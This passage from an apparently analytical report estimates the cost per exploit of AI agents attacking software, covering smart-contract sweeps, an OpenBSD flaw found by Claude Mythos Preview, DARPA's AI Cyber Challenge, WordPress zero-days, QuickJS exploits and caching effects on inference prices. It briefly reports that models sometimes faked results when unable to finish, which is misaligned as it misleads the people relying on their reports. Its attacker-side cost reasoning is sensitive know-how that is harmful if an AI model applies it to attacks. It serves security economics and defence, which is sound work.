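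An exploit worth $3.5 million would pay for 2.9 million runs at $1.22. Whether sweeps make money in the long run therefore depends mostly on how often such a contract turns up, and a sample of 2,849 is too small to estimate that. Xiao and colleagues found that the money an exploit brought in depended on how much the contract held at the time and had no meaningful relation to the contract's complexity. An attacker can look up the contract's holdings beforehand.

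*CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, tested agents on 200 contracts from real incidents. OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5 took $57.4 million in simulated money, and the model cost $2.39 per contract, or $478 in all. Each dollar spent on the model brought in about $120,000, compared with $1.06 in the sweep by Xiao and colleagues (recalculated here). GPT-5.5 is a newer model than GPT-5, but most of the difference probably comes from the targets, because real attackers had already made money from every contract in the benchmark.

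The prompts also named the type of flaw and the function that contained it. Huang and colleagues included these details to measure how well agents write exploits separately from how well they find flaws. In another task without these details, the same agent correctly identified both the type and the function in 37.5% of cases, at $1.30 per case. An attacker without the hints would have to pay for both finding the flaw and writing the exploit. This would raise the cost per exploit from $5.47 to about $22.50 (recalculated here), assuming that success in one step is independent of success in the other and that the exploit score of 43.7%, which gives credit for partial profits, works like a success rate.

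Training data can have the same effect as a hint, because a model trained on a report of an attack has in effect already received the description. Huang and colleagues found that detection scores were 12 to 16 points lower for attacks from 2025 or later than for older ones, which blog posts and audit reports had discussed more widely. Exploit scores were only 2 to 6 points lower.

### The $50 run and the $20,000 campaign

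The lowest cost figure for a serious flaw usually comes from choosing the successful run afterwards. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), published when Anthropic announced the model in April 2026, describes a 27-year-old flaw the model found in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw lets an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine that responds to ordinary network connections. The run that found it cost less than $50, but it was one of about a thousand runs that together cost less than $20,000. Anthropic gives only these two upper limits, and the second is 400 times the first. Carlini and colleagues warn that the $50 figure "only makes sense with full hindsight", because nobody can know beforehand which run will succeed.

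The thousand runs also produced several dozen other findings. If there were 40 in total, the average cost was about $500 per finding, which would be reasonable for a company that wants to fix as many flaws as possible. But the crash was the most critical finding, and an attacker who needed something that severe would have had to pay for the whole $20,000 campaign. At $50 an hour, that buys 400 hours of an expert's time, so the fair comparison is with what a human auditor would find in OpenBSD in ten weeks rather than in one hour.

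Carlini and colleagues narrowed the search before they started by asking the model to rate each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw. They began with the highest-rated files, and each run concentrated on a different one. Most of the gap between $50 and $20,000 thus comes from not knowing which file to look at. Once the flaw is public, an attacker can skip the other files, and $50 may be a fair estimate of the cost of one attempt. But one success isn't enough to estimate how many attempts the agent would need on that file.

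Carlini and colleagues give only a campaign total for FFmpeg, a widely used video-processing library. Several hundred runs cost about $10,000 and found several important flaws. They describe one in detail, a 16-year-old error in how FFmpeg handles a common video format, and think it would be hard to turn into a working exploit. Neither campaign total is a cost per exploit in the sense of the Illinois studies.

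### Curated tasks and recent incidents

EVMbench, a benchmark from OpenAI, Paradigm and OtterSec, contains 120 smart-contract flaws from public audit contests. Its creators concluded that agents' main difficulty was finding flaws, since the best agent exploited 72.2% of a curated subset. In *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026) repeated the exploit tasks with 15 combinations of model and settings. The best, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, fully solved nine of the 16 tasks and scored 61.1% with partial credit.

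Peng and colleagues then gave five agents 22 contracts that real attackers had exploited after mid-February 2026, too recently for any of the models to have seen the attacks in training. The agents had up to six hours per contract. None of the 110 attempts made a profit, so the test gives no finite cost per exploit. If the attempts were independent, zero successes in 110 would be compatible with a true success rate of up to 2.7%, or one exploit in every 37 runs (recalculated here). The actual upper limit is higher because the five agents attempted the same 22 contracts, so the attempts were not independent.

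A shortage of vulnerable contracts can't explain the drop from 61.1% to zero, because all 22 contracts were vulnerable. Failure to find the flaws explains only part of it. In a separate test, Claude Opus 4.6 detected 13 of the 20 flaws that Peng and colleagues could grade its answers on. The agents failed mostly at building an attack. They spent their time reading code and querying the blockchain, gave up after several failed transactions, or could not assemble the necessary sequence of loans, approvals and trades. Hints can help a great deal with such steps. In an experiment from the original EVMbench paper, human guidance raised an agent's exploit score from 65.2% to 95.7%.

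The zero is hard to reconcile with SCONE-bench, where Opus 4.5, an older model, exploited 13 of 20 contracts that attackers had robbed after its training data ended. The agents in SCONE-bench had up to eight attempts per contract, received the source code, token balances and trading information in advance, and could use a tool that found the best route for a trade. Peng and colleagues required their agents to collect the blockchain's state and obtain the tokens for the attack themselves. Some of the difference between 65% and zero is therefore probably due to SCONE-bench's easier set-up rather than to the contracts. The zero also applies only to the models that Peng and colleagues tested in early March 2026, and newer ones may do better.

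### When preselection is fair

Defenders of the benchmark figures can reply that attackers also select their websites and contracts rather than attacking at random, so a prevalence measured over all systems on the internet would make the agent look far too expensive. The sweep by Xiao and colleagues supports this reply. Without filters, it would have cost $11.5 million, most of it spent on contracts that held almost nothing.

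A filter belongs in a cost comparison if its cost is included and it uses only information an attacker could have before the attack. Filtering by a website's age, the money in a contract or the model's own ranking of files meets the second condition. Excluding flaws that the researchers could not reproduce fails it, because an attacker would already have to know the flaw. The same is true of choosing contracts because they have been robbed, telling the agent which function is vulnerable when nobody has published it, and counting only the run that succeeded. These choices can be reasonable when researchers want to measure what an agent can do, but the resulting cost applies only to an attacker who has the same knowledge for free.

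The CVE descriptions in the one-day study meet the second condition, since a one-day attacker works with published flaws by definition. The attacker still has to find a system that nobody has patched. Suppose that an automated scan costs *s* per system and reliably recognises the vulnerable version, which runs on a share *q* of systems. The attacker then scans 1/*q* systems for every run of the agent:

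> cost per exploit = (*s*/*q* + *c*) / *p*

If a scan costs one cent and one system in a hundred is vulnerable, the one-day study's figure rises from $8.80 to $11.30. Without the scan, an attacker who ran the agent on every system would pay $880. (Both results are recalculated here, and the scan price is an assumption.) The published figure is therefore roughly right for an attacker who can identify vulnerable systems cheaply, if those systems are as easy to exploit as the 15 in the benchmark. No such scan exists for unpublished flaws, so the agent's cost has to include the search.

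## Human labour behind the agent's figure: setup, supervision and checking

An agent can finish a run without human help and still depend on hours of human work before and after it. Besides preparing the agents and checking their results, Zhu and colleagues exploited all 14 flaws in the zero-day study by hand to confirm that the flaws were reproducible. They also checked that the agents did not look up the flaws with a search engine.

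Some of the human work lowered the cost per success. When Zhu and colleagues removed the hand-picked documents, the overall success rate fell by a factor of 2.1. When they kept the specialist agents but called them at random, without the planning structure, it fell by a factor of 13. If a run cost the same in each case, a success would have cost about $51 without the documents and $317 without the planning structure, instead of $24.4 (recalculated here).

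The calculations below use a labour rate of $60 an hour, or a dollar a minute, unless a source gives its own. The tester in the ARTEMIS comparison earned about that much.

### Approving commands

In *AutoPentest*, Henke (2025) tested an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4o against three practice machines from Hack The Box, a training platform for hackers. The user enters a target's address and the agent carries out the attack, but by default a person has to approve every shell command. Henke used these approvals to keep the agent on the right machine and to prevent attacks that would overload it, since the platform forbids them. He very rarely refused a command. He also selected the documents for eight specialist agents and checked their web searches for published solutions.

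The ten runs cost $96.20 in tokens. Henke gave the agent two hours on each machine, so someone had to be available for about six hours, which adds $360. He then spent two hours on each machine with ChatGPT, copying its commands into a terminal and the results back into the chat. This took a $20 subscription and another six hours.

In their best runs, the agent completed 13 of the 63 steps in the official solutions and ChatGPT completed 12, and neither took over a machine. Counting six hours of human labour for each, the agent cost $456 and the ChatGPT method $380. Six hours is an upper estimate for the agent, because a person can do other work between approvals. If nobody has to approve commands, the agent costs $96, about a quarter as much as the ChatGPT method (recalculated here).

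Approval didn't prevent waste either. One run cost $41.10, almost half the total, mainly because a specialist agent kept repeating commands that had failed.

### Fixed and recurring labour

The table sorts the human work by what makes it increase and by who would need it outside a study. The last two columns are this report's own judgements.

| Work | Grows with | Needed by an attacker? | Needed by a company testing its own systems? |
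|---|---|---|---|
| Building the scaffold | One-off, plus upkeep | Yes, unless a free one will do | Yes, unless a free one will do |
| Choosing documents | Types of flaw | Often | Often |
| Exploiting each flaw by hand beforehand | Targets | No | No |
| Supplying user accounts | Targets | If the attack needs one | If the test needs one |
| Approving commands | Running time | Rarely | On live systems |
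| Checking for copied solutions | Runs | No | No |
| Confirming claimed exploits | Claims | If the target gives no sign of success | Yes |

Research ethics and the test platform's rules explain most of the approvals in Henke's study, and safety also explains the observers in the ARTEMIS study. Researchers check for copied solutions to keep an experiment valid, but an attacker does not need these checks and can use any published solution they find.

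One-off work costs less per exploit when more exploits share it:

> cost per exploit = fixed cost ÷ number of exploits + marginal cost

The marginal cost is the cost of one more exploit once the system exists. If Zhu and colleagues' agents took 100 hours to build at $60 an hour, setup would cost $6,000. Adding the $24.4 per success, the average exploit would cost $624 if the system produced ten and $25 if it produced 10,000. The study's hour and a half of human work per exploit would cost $90 at the same hourly rate, so the agents would be cheaper overall once they had produced 92 exploits.

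The cost per exploit of work repeated for every target doesn't fall as a campaign grows. If Zhu and colleagues spent 15 minutes adapting the prompt to each target, that would add about $36 per exploited flaw at the study's success rate of 42% within five runs (calculated here).

Leaving out the fixed cost is fair when estimating what one more exploit costs, or when an attacker can download a finished scaffold. It also matches a human estimate that leaves out the expert's years of training. It is misleading for a small campaign or a scaffold that works on only a few targets. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026) warn in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* that tailoring a scaffold to a known type of bug can make a system look stronger while narrowing what it can discover. The fixed cost is then spread over fewer exploits.

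### The $152 task in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest for systems that find and fix flaws in open-source software. In the 2025 final, seven systems ran for about 143 hours without human help. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives an average cost of about $152 per competition task. It compares this with bug bounties, the rewards companies pay for reported flaws, which range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. Kathleen Fisher of DARPA called the figure "super, super cheap compared to the time that it would take a person".

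In *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, the programme's manager, Carney, says a completed task could be an input that triggered a flaw, a patch, a correct verdict on another tool's warning, or a bundle that linked such results, so it was not necessarily a new flaw. The teams spent $359,000 in the final, $82,000 of it on language models and the rest on computing. At $152 per completed task, that would be about 2,360 tasks. But the systems found only 54 of the 63 flaws that the organisers had planted, plus 18 real ones, or about $5,000 per distinct flaw (recalculated here).

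Part of the gap arises because several teams found the same flaws and received separate credit for patches. Duplicate submissions probably explain much of the rest. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) found in *SoK*, their systematic analysis of the contest, that one team's system submitted more than 1,200 inputs for a single flaw. If DARPA counted all of these as successes, the average without them would be about $310.

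The $152 also leaves out the work of building the systems. After the semifinal, DARPA (2024) awarded each of the seven finalists $2 million. According to Trail of Bits (2025), the company that came second, the money was for a further year of work on the systems. The awards total $14 million, 39 times what the teams spent in the final.

Trail of Bits found 28 flaws at a running cost of $39,600, or about $1,400 each. Adding the $2 million in prize money raises this to about $73,000 each. If the same system went on to find 10,000 flaws at the same running cost per flaw, each would cost about $1,600 (recalculated here). The prize is a poor measure of the labour, though, because it isn't a record of expenses. Trail of Bits says the seven systems together took "thousands of hours" to create, and even 10,000 hours at $60 an hour would come to only $600,000.

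Much of this labour went into making systems that could run unattended, since the contest did not allow human supervision. Zhang and colleagues think one project, which needed about a terabyte of disk space, probably contributed to two of the leading systems falling behind. A person on duty might have fixed such a problem in minutes, so brief supervision can sometimes replace a lot of engineering.

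The winners, Team Atlanta, had separate groups for C, Java, patching and other parts of the system. They also tested the system daily to catch sudden changes in performance as language models developed. Some of the "fixed" cost therefore recurs for as long as the system is in use.

The teams agreed to release their systems as open-source software, so a later user can reasonably leave the original development cost out of their own figure. Adapting the systems still takes work, and DARPA and its partner agency offered another $1.4 million in prizes for using the technology in critical infrastructure. Trail of Bits says its system runs on a laptop, while Team Atlanta's competition version needs a large cloud installation.

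### What checking costs

Pesoli and colleagues treat checking as part of producing a finding, because an unchecked report may turn out to be worthless. Their formulas give:

> checking cost per confirmed finding = (candidates × hours per check × hourly cost) ÷ confirmed findings

A candidate is a flaw that the agent has reported but nobody has confirmed yet. If a share *π* of candidates are genuine, the checking cost per confirmed finding is hours per check × hourly cost ÷ *π*. A half-hour check at $60 an hour costs $30 per confirmed finding if every candidate is genuine, $60 if half are, and $300 if one in ten is. Each false positive adds the cost of the tokens that produced it and of the time someone spends rejecting it.

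The formula uses a single average time for all checks. If confirming a genuine flaw takes *t* hours, rejecting a false one takes *r* hours and the hourly cost is *w*, the checking cost per confirmed finding becomes:

> *w* × (*t* + *r* × (1 − *π*)/*π*)

If one candidate in five is genuine and every candidate takes an hour to check, at $60 an hour, checking costs $300 per confirmed finding. If a reviewer can dismiss each false one in ten minutes, the cost falls to $100 (both figures calculated here). Clear evidence from the agent, such as an input that reproduces the flaw, can therefore save a lot of labour even if the share of false positives stays the same.

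Pesoli and colleagues apply their formula to a project in which Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to search nearly 6,000 files of the Firefox browser. Anthropic submitted 112 reports, and Mozilla, which develops Firefox, accepted 22 as vulnerabilities. Pesoli and colleagues assume that each report took between half an hour and two hours to check, at $100 to $250 an hour. Checking would then have cost $5,600 to $56,000, or $255 to $2,545 per accepted vulnerability. They present this as a sensitivity check, since neither the hours spent checking nor the cost of running the model is public.

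Zhang and colleagues recorded their checking time when they tested two patching agents on the 63 planted flaws from the AI Cyber Challenge. Model use cost $119.53 for Anthropic's Claude Code and $221.69 for a simpler agent called MultiRetrieval. Checking the patches took one person-week per agent, or $2,400 assuming a 40-hour week at $60 an hour.

The manual review was necessary because 20 of Claude Code's 53 patches and 26 of MultiRetrieval's 57 passed every automatic test but were still wrong. Some stopped the crash without repairing its cause, and others broke something else. The model cost per correct patch was $3.62 for Claude Code and $7.15 for MultiRetrieval, but with checking included it was $76 and $85 (recalculated here). Patches are harder to judge than many exploits, so these amounts don't apply directly to attacks.

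### The $20 WordPress zero-day

A recent case with a published checking time involves WordPress plugins, which are add-ons for websites built with WordPress. Help Net Security's *$20 per zero-day is already the WordPress plugin reality* covers a conference talk by researchers from the security companies TrendAI and CHT Security. In three days they built a system in which AI agents read a plugin's code for flaws, install the plugin in a test environment and try each suspected flaw in a browser. The system found more than 300 critical zero-days in 72 hours of scanning, and Steven Yu of TrendAI put the average cost at about $20 each.

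Yu's team checked every finding by hand, which took 30 to 60 minutes and cost $30 to $60 per vulnerability. This raises the total cost of each one from $20 to between $50 and $80. Checking 300 findings takes 150 to 300 hours, so one person working 40 hours a week would need about four to eight weeks to review three days of scanning. Yu called human review the main bottleneck.

Building the system adds much less than checking its findings, because there were so many to check. Each person who spent three eight-hour days building it cost $1,440, or less than $5 per finding (calculated here). In the AI Cyber Challenge, by contrast, building was the larger labour cost.

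The automatic browser test eliminated more than 80% of false positives before anyone looked at them. Suppose the agents produced four false candidates for every genuine one. Checking all five by hand would cost $150 to $300 per confirmed flaw. A filter that removed 80% of the false candidates and kept every genuine one would leave an average of 1.8 to check, which would cost $54 to $108 (calculated here). The $30 to $60 above is therefore a minimum, which applies only if no false positives reached the reviewers.

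The figure of $20 per finding is hard to reproduce. At that price, 300 findings would cost $6,000. The system's dashboard recorded about 222 million tokens, which implies a price of about $27 per million. Pesoli and colleagues list Claude Opus 4.6 at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, so even if every token had been an output token, the total would have been only $5,550. The $20 may include other costs, the dashboard may have missed some tokens, or the researchers may have used a more expensive model.

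Yu warned that the figure depends heavily on the quality of the code. Volunteers maintain many WordPress plugins without a security budget, and each flaw would probably cost more to find in better-protected software.

### What an attacker can leave out

Yu's team had to check its findings because it planned to report them to the developers. An attacker has no report to write and can often check an exploit by trying it on the target, so a false positive means a failed attempt rather than an hour of an expert's time. The WordPress system had already tested each flaw on a running copy of the plugin, so $20 may be closer to an attacker's true cost than $50 to $80.

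Intruder, a security company, reports that its system found an SQL injection in a WordPress plugin with more than 300,000 users and exploited it with "no human in the loop". This shows that a system can handle both steps without supervision, but one can't tell from a single success how many false leads there were or what they cost.

Some human work remains for attackers too. According to Yu, agents get stuck when an exploit needs a working payment key, a valid user account or a code sent by text message. A person has to obtain these, often separately for each target.

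A company that wants to fix its software has further costs, so Pesoli and colleagues add separate terms for preparing a fix and for the time maintainers spend reviewing and releasing it. In open-source projects, volunteers often do this work unpaid, so it doesn't appear in the bill of whoever ran the agent.

Automation may also reduce these costs. Wordfence's *A New Threat Landscape Meets A New Kind of Defender* (2026) describes an AI-assisted tool that sorts reports from human researchers and from the company's own agent, which had found 202 vulnerabilities. Wordfence says the tool has "massively accelerated" its work, but the company is describing its own product.

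Such tools can replace people more fully when a program can recognise a correct result. Team Atlanta confirmed flaws using crashes and other automatic error signals, but considered a patch that passed the same tests only "likely correct".

The figure for human experts usually includes some checking already, because an expert who exploits a flaw by hand sees it work. Therefore, for a company choosing between an agent and a hired tester, the fair figure for the WordPress system is at least $50 to $80 per flaw.

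## Tools, infrastructure and what counts as an exploit

The $50 to $80 figure for a WordPress flaw is the cost of a confirmed vulnerability. Other figures that people quote as a cost per exploit are for an unconfirmed report, a crash in a test program or one employee's password.

Pesoli and colleagues distinguish unconfirmed candidates from several other kinds of output. An accepted vulnerability is one that the software's maintainers have confirmed. It is exploitable if an attacker has a credible way to use it. An exploit chain combines flaws and techniques to gain access or control under real conditions. A proof of concept may show only that a flaw can be triggered.

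The table below gives a cost for each kind of output and for some steps in between. Three of the sources are new. Quantro Security's *The $3 Exploit* (2026), a press release, covers proofs of concept. Heelan's *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* covers working exploits, and Happe and Cito's *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (2025) covers compromised accounts.

| Output | Target | Cost of one | What the figure covers |
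|---|---|---|---|
| Reported finding | OpenBSD | At most $417 to $833 | All runs, assuming 24 to 48 findings |
| Confirmed flaw | WordPress plugins | $50 to $80 | Average, with human checking |
| Verified proof of concept | Published flaws | $2.83 | Median, apparently of successes only |
| Exploit with defences removed | Firefox | About $2,000 | All attempts, two successes |
| Working exploit | QuickJS, hardest task | $50 or $150 | Winning run, or all parallel runs |
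| Compromised account | Practice company network | $17.47 | Average of six runs |
| Theft in a simulation | Smart contracts | $1,738 | Whole sweep, two successes |

The costs don't rise steadily down the table, because the targets and starting points differ. A proof of concept costs less than an unconfirmed finding because Quantro's agents started from published flaws, while Claude Mythos Preview had to find its own in OpenBSD. Market prices also suggest that these outputs differ in kind. Vlcek reports in *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* that brokers pay up to $9 million for a phone exploit that needs no click from the victim.

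The Firefox exploits show that a successful result may have little practical use. Anthropic spent about $4,000 on several hundred attempts and got two crude exploits, about $2,000 each, that worked in a test environment without some of the browser's security features. Pesoli and colleagues point out that Firefox's other defences would have stopped both. The $2,000 is therefore not the cost of an exploit that works against an ordinary user's browser.

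The cost per exploit can vary greatly depending on how far an exploit has to get before it counts. *ExploitBench* (2026) divides the exploitation of V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, into 16 stages. In results reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Mythos Outperforms GPT5.5 on Google Chrome Vulnerability Exploits* (2026), Mythos reached the highest tier, running code of the attacker's choice, on 21 of 41 flaws, with occasional human hints. GPT-5.5 reached it on two. If running each model cost $10 per flaw, a full exploit would cost about $20 with Mythos and $205 with GPT-5.5 (calculated here). But GPT-5.5 scored 5.51 out of 16 on average, against 9.90 for Mythos, so the gap in cost would be much smaller if an early stage counted as a success.

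### Quantro's $2.83 proof of concept

In July 2026 Quantro Security, which sells security automation, announced that its agents had produced verified proofs of concept for 2,183 of 3,029 published flaws, or 72%. The medians were $2.83 in computing costs, 11 minutes and 308,000 tokens. The token figure is slightly below the average for a run in the 2024 study of one-day vulnerabilities.

Quantro is a vendor testing its own argument that AI has made unpatched flaws cheap to exploit, and it released two tools based on that idea alongside the study. Its partner Loginsoft verified the method and findings but had also supplied data for the study. Quantro says a skilled researcher would typically need "days or weeks" for the same result, but its announcement includes no measurement to support this.

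The checks on each exploit sound careful as described in Callahan (2026), *The $3 Exploit*, a secondary account that appears to be AI-written. The system builds a vulnerable copy of the software, runs the exploit and looks for a sign of success it specified beforehand. The exploit must then fail on the patched version, and a harmless input must not produce the same sign. Quantro's co-founder Mehul Revankar explains in Techstrong TV's *Quantro Security Reframes AI Vulnerability Exploitation* that the models sometimes faked a result when they couldn't complete a task, which is why such controls are necessary. He also gives slightly different figures, about $3.05 and 13 minutes.

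According to Callahan, the sample came mostly from open-source software and included only flaws that the system could reproduce in a container, a self-contained package that runs a program on any server. Harder targets cost more. Anyday Security's *"No Public PoC" Is Dead* (2026) gives a median of $25.42, nine times Quantro's, for patched flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers and the Windows and Linux kernels. Anyday, another vendor, gave the open-weight model GLM-5.3 only the public advisory and the patch. Anyday counts a reproducible crash as the lowest level of success. One run that gained full control of a Linux machine cost $48.65.

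Attackers may never use a proof of concept, even if it was cheap to produce. Of the flaws that Quantro's agents exploited, 89% were missing from the US government's catalogue of flaws known to have been exploited in real attacks. Quantro takes this as a warning that defenders are ignoring easy targets, but it may also mean that attackers have little use for most of these flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck found evidence of real attacks for 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with AI, or 1.3%, which is about the same rate as for vulnerabilities in general. Anthropic had reported more than 23,000 findings from Project Glasswing, but only 126 had become published CVE entries, perhaps partly because many were still awaiting a fix.

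### Why a median is lower than the buyer's cost

Suppose that an agent attempts ten flaws and exploits seven of them, at costs of $1, $1, $2, $3, $5, $9 and $14. It fails on the other three after spending $10, $15 and $24. These invented numbers give three different costs per exploit:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Median success | The fourth of the seven costs | $3 |
| Mean success | $35 ÷ 7 | $5 |
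| Buyer's cost per exploit | ($35 + $49) ÷ 7 | $12 |

The buyer pays four times the median. If the most expensive success had cost $28 instead of $14, the buyer's cost would rise to $14 per exploit, but the median would still be $3 because it doesn't depend on how expensive the upper half is. This matters for agents because their costs usually include a few very long runs. Leaving out failures further widens the gap between the median and what the buyer pays.

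The median is still useful to a defender who wants to know how little it costs to exploit the easier flaws. Half of the successes in the example cost $3 or less. But multiplying the median by the number of exploits doesn't give the total cost.

Quantro's announcement gives neither the mean cost nor the cost of the 846 failures. If successes cost $2.83 on average and failures cost the same, each proof of concept would cost $3.93. If failures cost 3.4 times as much, as they did for Codex with GPT-5 in *Baselines Before Architecture*, each would cost $6.56. If they cost eight times as much, as measured for GPT-5.5, each would cost $11.60 (all recalculated here). These estimates are probably still too low, because $2.83 is the median cost of a success and the mean is likely to be higher.

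### Heelan's QuickJS exploits

In January 2026 the security researcher Sean Heelan tested agents on writing exploits, which is harder than triggering a flaw. He gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 an unpublished flaw in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript. One of his agents had found the flaw earlier, so his figures exclude the cost of finding it. The agents wrote more than 40 exploits across six scenarios with different defences and goals. GPT-5.2 succeeded in all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 in four.

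Heelan made ten runs per agent and limited each to 30 million tokens, which cost about $30 with Opus 4.5. Most of the challenges took less than an hour. The hardest needed a higher limit. The agent had to write a file even though Heelan had removed QuickJS's own functions for doing so and switched on several defences. GPT-5.2 succeeded in just over three hours with 50 million tokens, or about $50. But Heelan was running four agents in parallel and puts the true cost closer to $150. The $50 figure covers only the successful run, which could be identified only in hindsight, as with the $50 run on OpenBSD.

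Heelan thinks that the number of tokens an organisation can buy, rather than the number of hackers it employs, may soon limit how many exploits it can develop. He gives two conditions for a task to work this way:

1. The agent can search for a solution without human help. It needs a suitable environment and tools, and a model good enough to make progress as it spends more tokens.
2. The agent can check its solution quickly and accurately, again without a human.

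Exploit development meets both conditions well because the agent can work on its own copy of the program, and a simple test can show whether the exploit makes the program do something it normally can't.

Heelan warns that QuickJS has less than a tenth of the code of a major browser's JavaScript engine. A case that the security company Hacktron described in April 2026 suggests how much more it can cost to exploit a larger target. One of its researchers used Claude Opus to build a full exploit chain against the outdated version of Chrome inside the chat program Discord. This took 2.3 billion tokens, $2,283 in model fees and about 20 hours of human help when the model got stuck. At $60 an hour for labour, the total is about $3,480, or 23 times the cost of Heelan's hardest exploit (calculated here). The model also didn't meet Heelan's first condition, because it couldn't finish without help.

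### The $17.47 account

Happe and Cito tested an agent inside a network, where an exploit is only one step towards the attacker's goal. They used Game of Active Directory, a practice network that imitates a large company's. Active Directory is the Microsoft system that many companies use to manage users and passwords. OpenAI's o1 planned the attack, and GPT-4o chose and ran the commands. In each of six two-hour runs, the agent compromised one to three accounts, usually by obtaining a working password.

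The published $17.47 is the average of the six runs' costs per account, so a run that compromised one account for $35.68 counts as much as one that compromised three for $18.30. Dividing the total cost of $138.93 by all 11 compromises gives $12.63. But the runs compromised the same accounts repeatedly, so an attacker who paid for all six would have only five different accounts, at $27.79 each (recalculated here).

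In this kind of test, the attacker's final goal is usually control of the whole network, not just an account. Happe and Cito report only accounts and promising leads, so their figures don't show what a takeover would cost.

### Costs usually priced at zero

Most of these figures cover little besides model fees. Whether the other costs are negligible depends on the task.

**Servers.** Anthropic charges $0.08 an hour to host an agent, so an 11-minute run costs 1.5 cents, which is negligible even next to $2.83. But large searches can need far more computing. In the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, the teams spent $277,000 on computing other than language models, more than three times what they spent on the models. Companies may also leave infrastructure they already own out of their cost figures. Mozilla used its existing systems for automated testing and bug tracking when it searched Firefox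 with Mythos.

**Test copies of the target** are cheap when an agent can download free software and start it automatically, as in Quantro's study. Otherwise they can cost much more than running the model. According to a talk abstract published by OWASP (2026), a software-security organisation, most public proofs of concept don't work as published, almost always because of problems with the test environment. For *CVE-Bench*, people needed 5 to 24 hours per flaw to set up the application and write a working exploit. At $60 an hour, that is $300 to $1,440, though only part of it pays for the test copy. Testers may also have to buy commercial software and devices. Quantro's sample excludes flaws that its system couldn't reproduce, so its median doesn't reflect the cost of the difficult ones.

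Happe and Cito's agent used 72 command-line tools on a free version of Linux made for security testing. A commercial tool with a $500 licence (an invented price) would add $50 per run over ten runs but only 50 cents over a thousand. Even free tools can take up time. In early tests the agent installed a vulnerability scanner whose database could take up to six hours to update, so Happe and Cito banned the scanner.

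CVE entries are free, but an attacker may have to pay for other information. Happe and Cito gave their agent a list of likely usernames to stand in for research that an attacker would do beforehand. Such a list may cost very little to collect, but if an attack depends on stolen passwords that the attacker has to buy, the data could cost more than using the model.

**Capital.** Agents in SCONE-bench started with 1,000,000 native tokens, the blockchain's own currency. Anthropic tested the exploits only in simulators, so no one had to raise this money. Even at $100 per token, the starting balance would be worth $100 million, although an attack may need only a small part of it. An attacker who borrows the money and gets it back pays only interest. Borrowing $100,000 for a day at 10% a year costs about $27, a quarter of the sweep's average profit of $109 per exploit. Losing the $100,000 would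 wipe out the profit from more than 900 exploits (calculated here).

### What a sandbox leaves out

A sandbox also leaves out much of what can go wrong in a real attack. The exploit may not reach its target, or defenders may notice the attacker. The attacker may also lose access to accounts or equipment and have to replace them.

Heelan thinks whether more tokens can solve a task depends partly on a third property, the freedom to fail without ending the attack. An agent can develop an exploit on its own computer, fail as often as necessary and use only the version that works. Moving through someone else's network requires some trial and error on the real system, where a single mistake can end the attack. He therefore thinks his experiment is less informative about these later steps.

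Suppose that each live attempt costs *a*, succeeds with probability *s*, and causes a further loss *L* if it fails. If the attacker uses an exploit that cost *E* for *N* successful intrusions, the average cost is:

> cost per intrusion = *E*/*N* + (*a* + (1 − *s*) × *L*) / *s*

In this hypothetical example, only the $150 cost of Heelan's exploit is a real figure. If the exploit led to 100 intrusions, developing it would add $1.50 to the cost of each. If a live attempt costs $20, a failure costs another $200 and one attempt in five succeeds, an intrusion costs about $902, including the $1.50. If nine in ten succeed because nobody is watching, it costs about $46. In both cases, a free exploit would save only $1.50 per intrusion. An attacker who needed a new exploit for every target would save $150 per target.

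## Inference prices and what their fall changes

Fang and colleagues published the token counts and prices behind the $3.52 run in their study of one-day vulnerabilities, so anyone can recalculate the run's cost with a newer price list.

### One run at several prices

Only the inference prices vary between rows of the table. Every row uses the run's 347,000 input and 1,700 output tokens, the 40% success rate and the human estimate of $25. The rows below the first are this report's own calculations.

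| Prices | Input, per million | Output, per million | Cost per run | Cost per success | Human ÷ agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, April 2024 | $10 | $30 | $3.52 | $8.80 | 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, late 2026 | $4 | $20 | $1.42 | $3.56 | 7 |
| A model at half that price | $2 | $10 | $0.71 | $1.78 | 14 |
| Opus 5.5 with caching | $4, or $0.20 if cached | $20 | $0.21 | $0.52 | 48 |

Caching lowers the cost far more than halving the price does, because most of each request repeats the one before. Suppose each of the roughly 24 actions in a run adds the same amount of text, *d*. The first request then contains *d*, the second 2*d*, and so on up to 24*d*, for a total of 300*d*. Only 24*d* of this, or 8%, is new, and the other 92% can come from the cache.

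The last row is a best case. It leaves out any charge for storing text in the cache, and an agent loses the discount if the cache expires during a slow command or if the scaffold rewrites earlier parts of the conversation.

Caching also changes which tokens account for most of the cost. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), a study of coding agents, cached input made up 90% to 94% of the tokens but 27% to 38% of the cost at the list prices of the model Kimi K3. Output made up about 3% of the tokens and at least half of the cost. In the GPT-4 run, output was 0.5% of the tokens. If output had been 3%, the run in the last row would have cost about $0.38 instead of $0.21 (recalculated here).

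A change in prices can even reverse which of two runs is cheaper. *Token Complexity Theory for AI-Augmented Computing* (2026) proves that their ranking by cost can depend on the ratio of the input price to the output price. For example, an invented run with 200,000 input and 40,000 output tokens costs $3.20 at GPT-4's prices, less than the real run's $3.52. At the Opus 5.5 prices without caching, it costs $1.60, more than the real run's $1.42. Readers therefore can't update a study's costs to new prices if it publishes only dollar amounts.

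### Combining figures from different years

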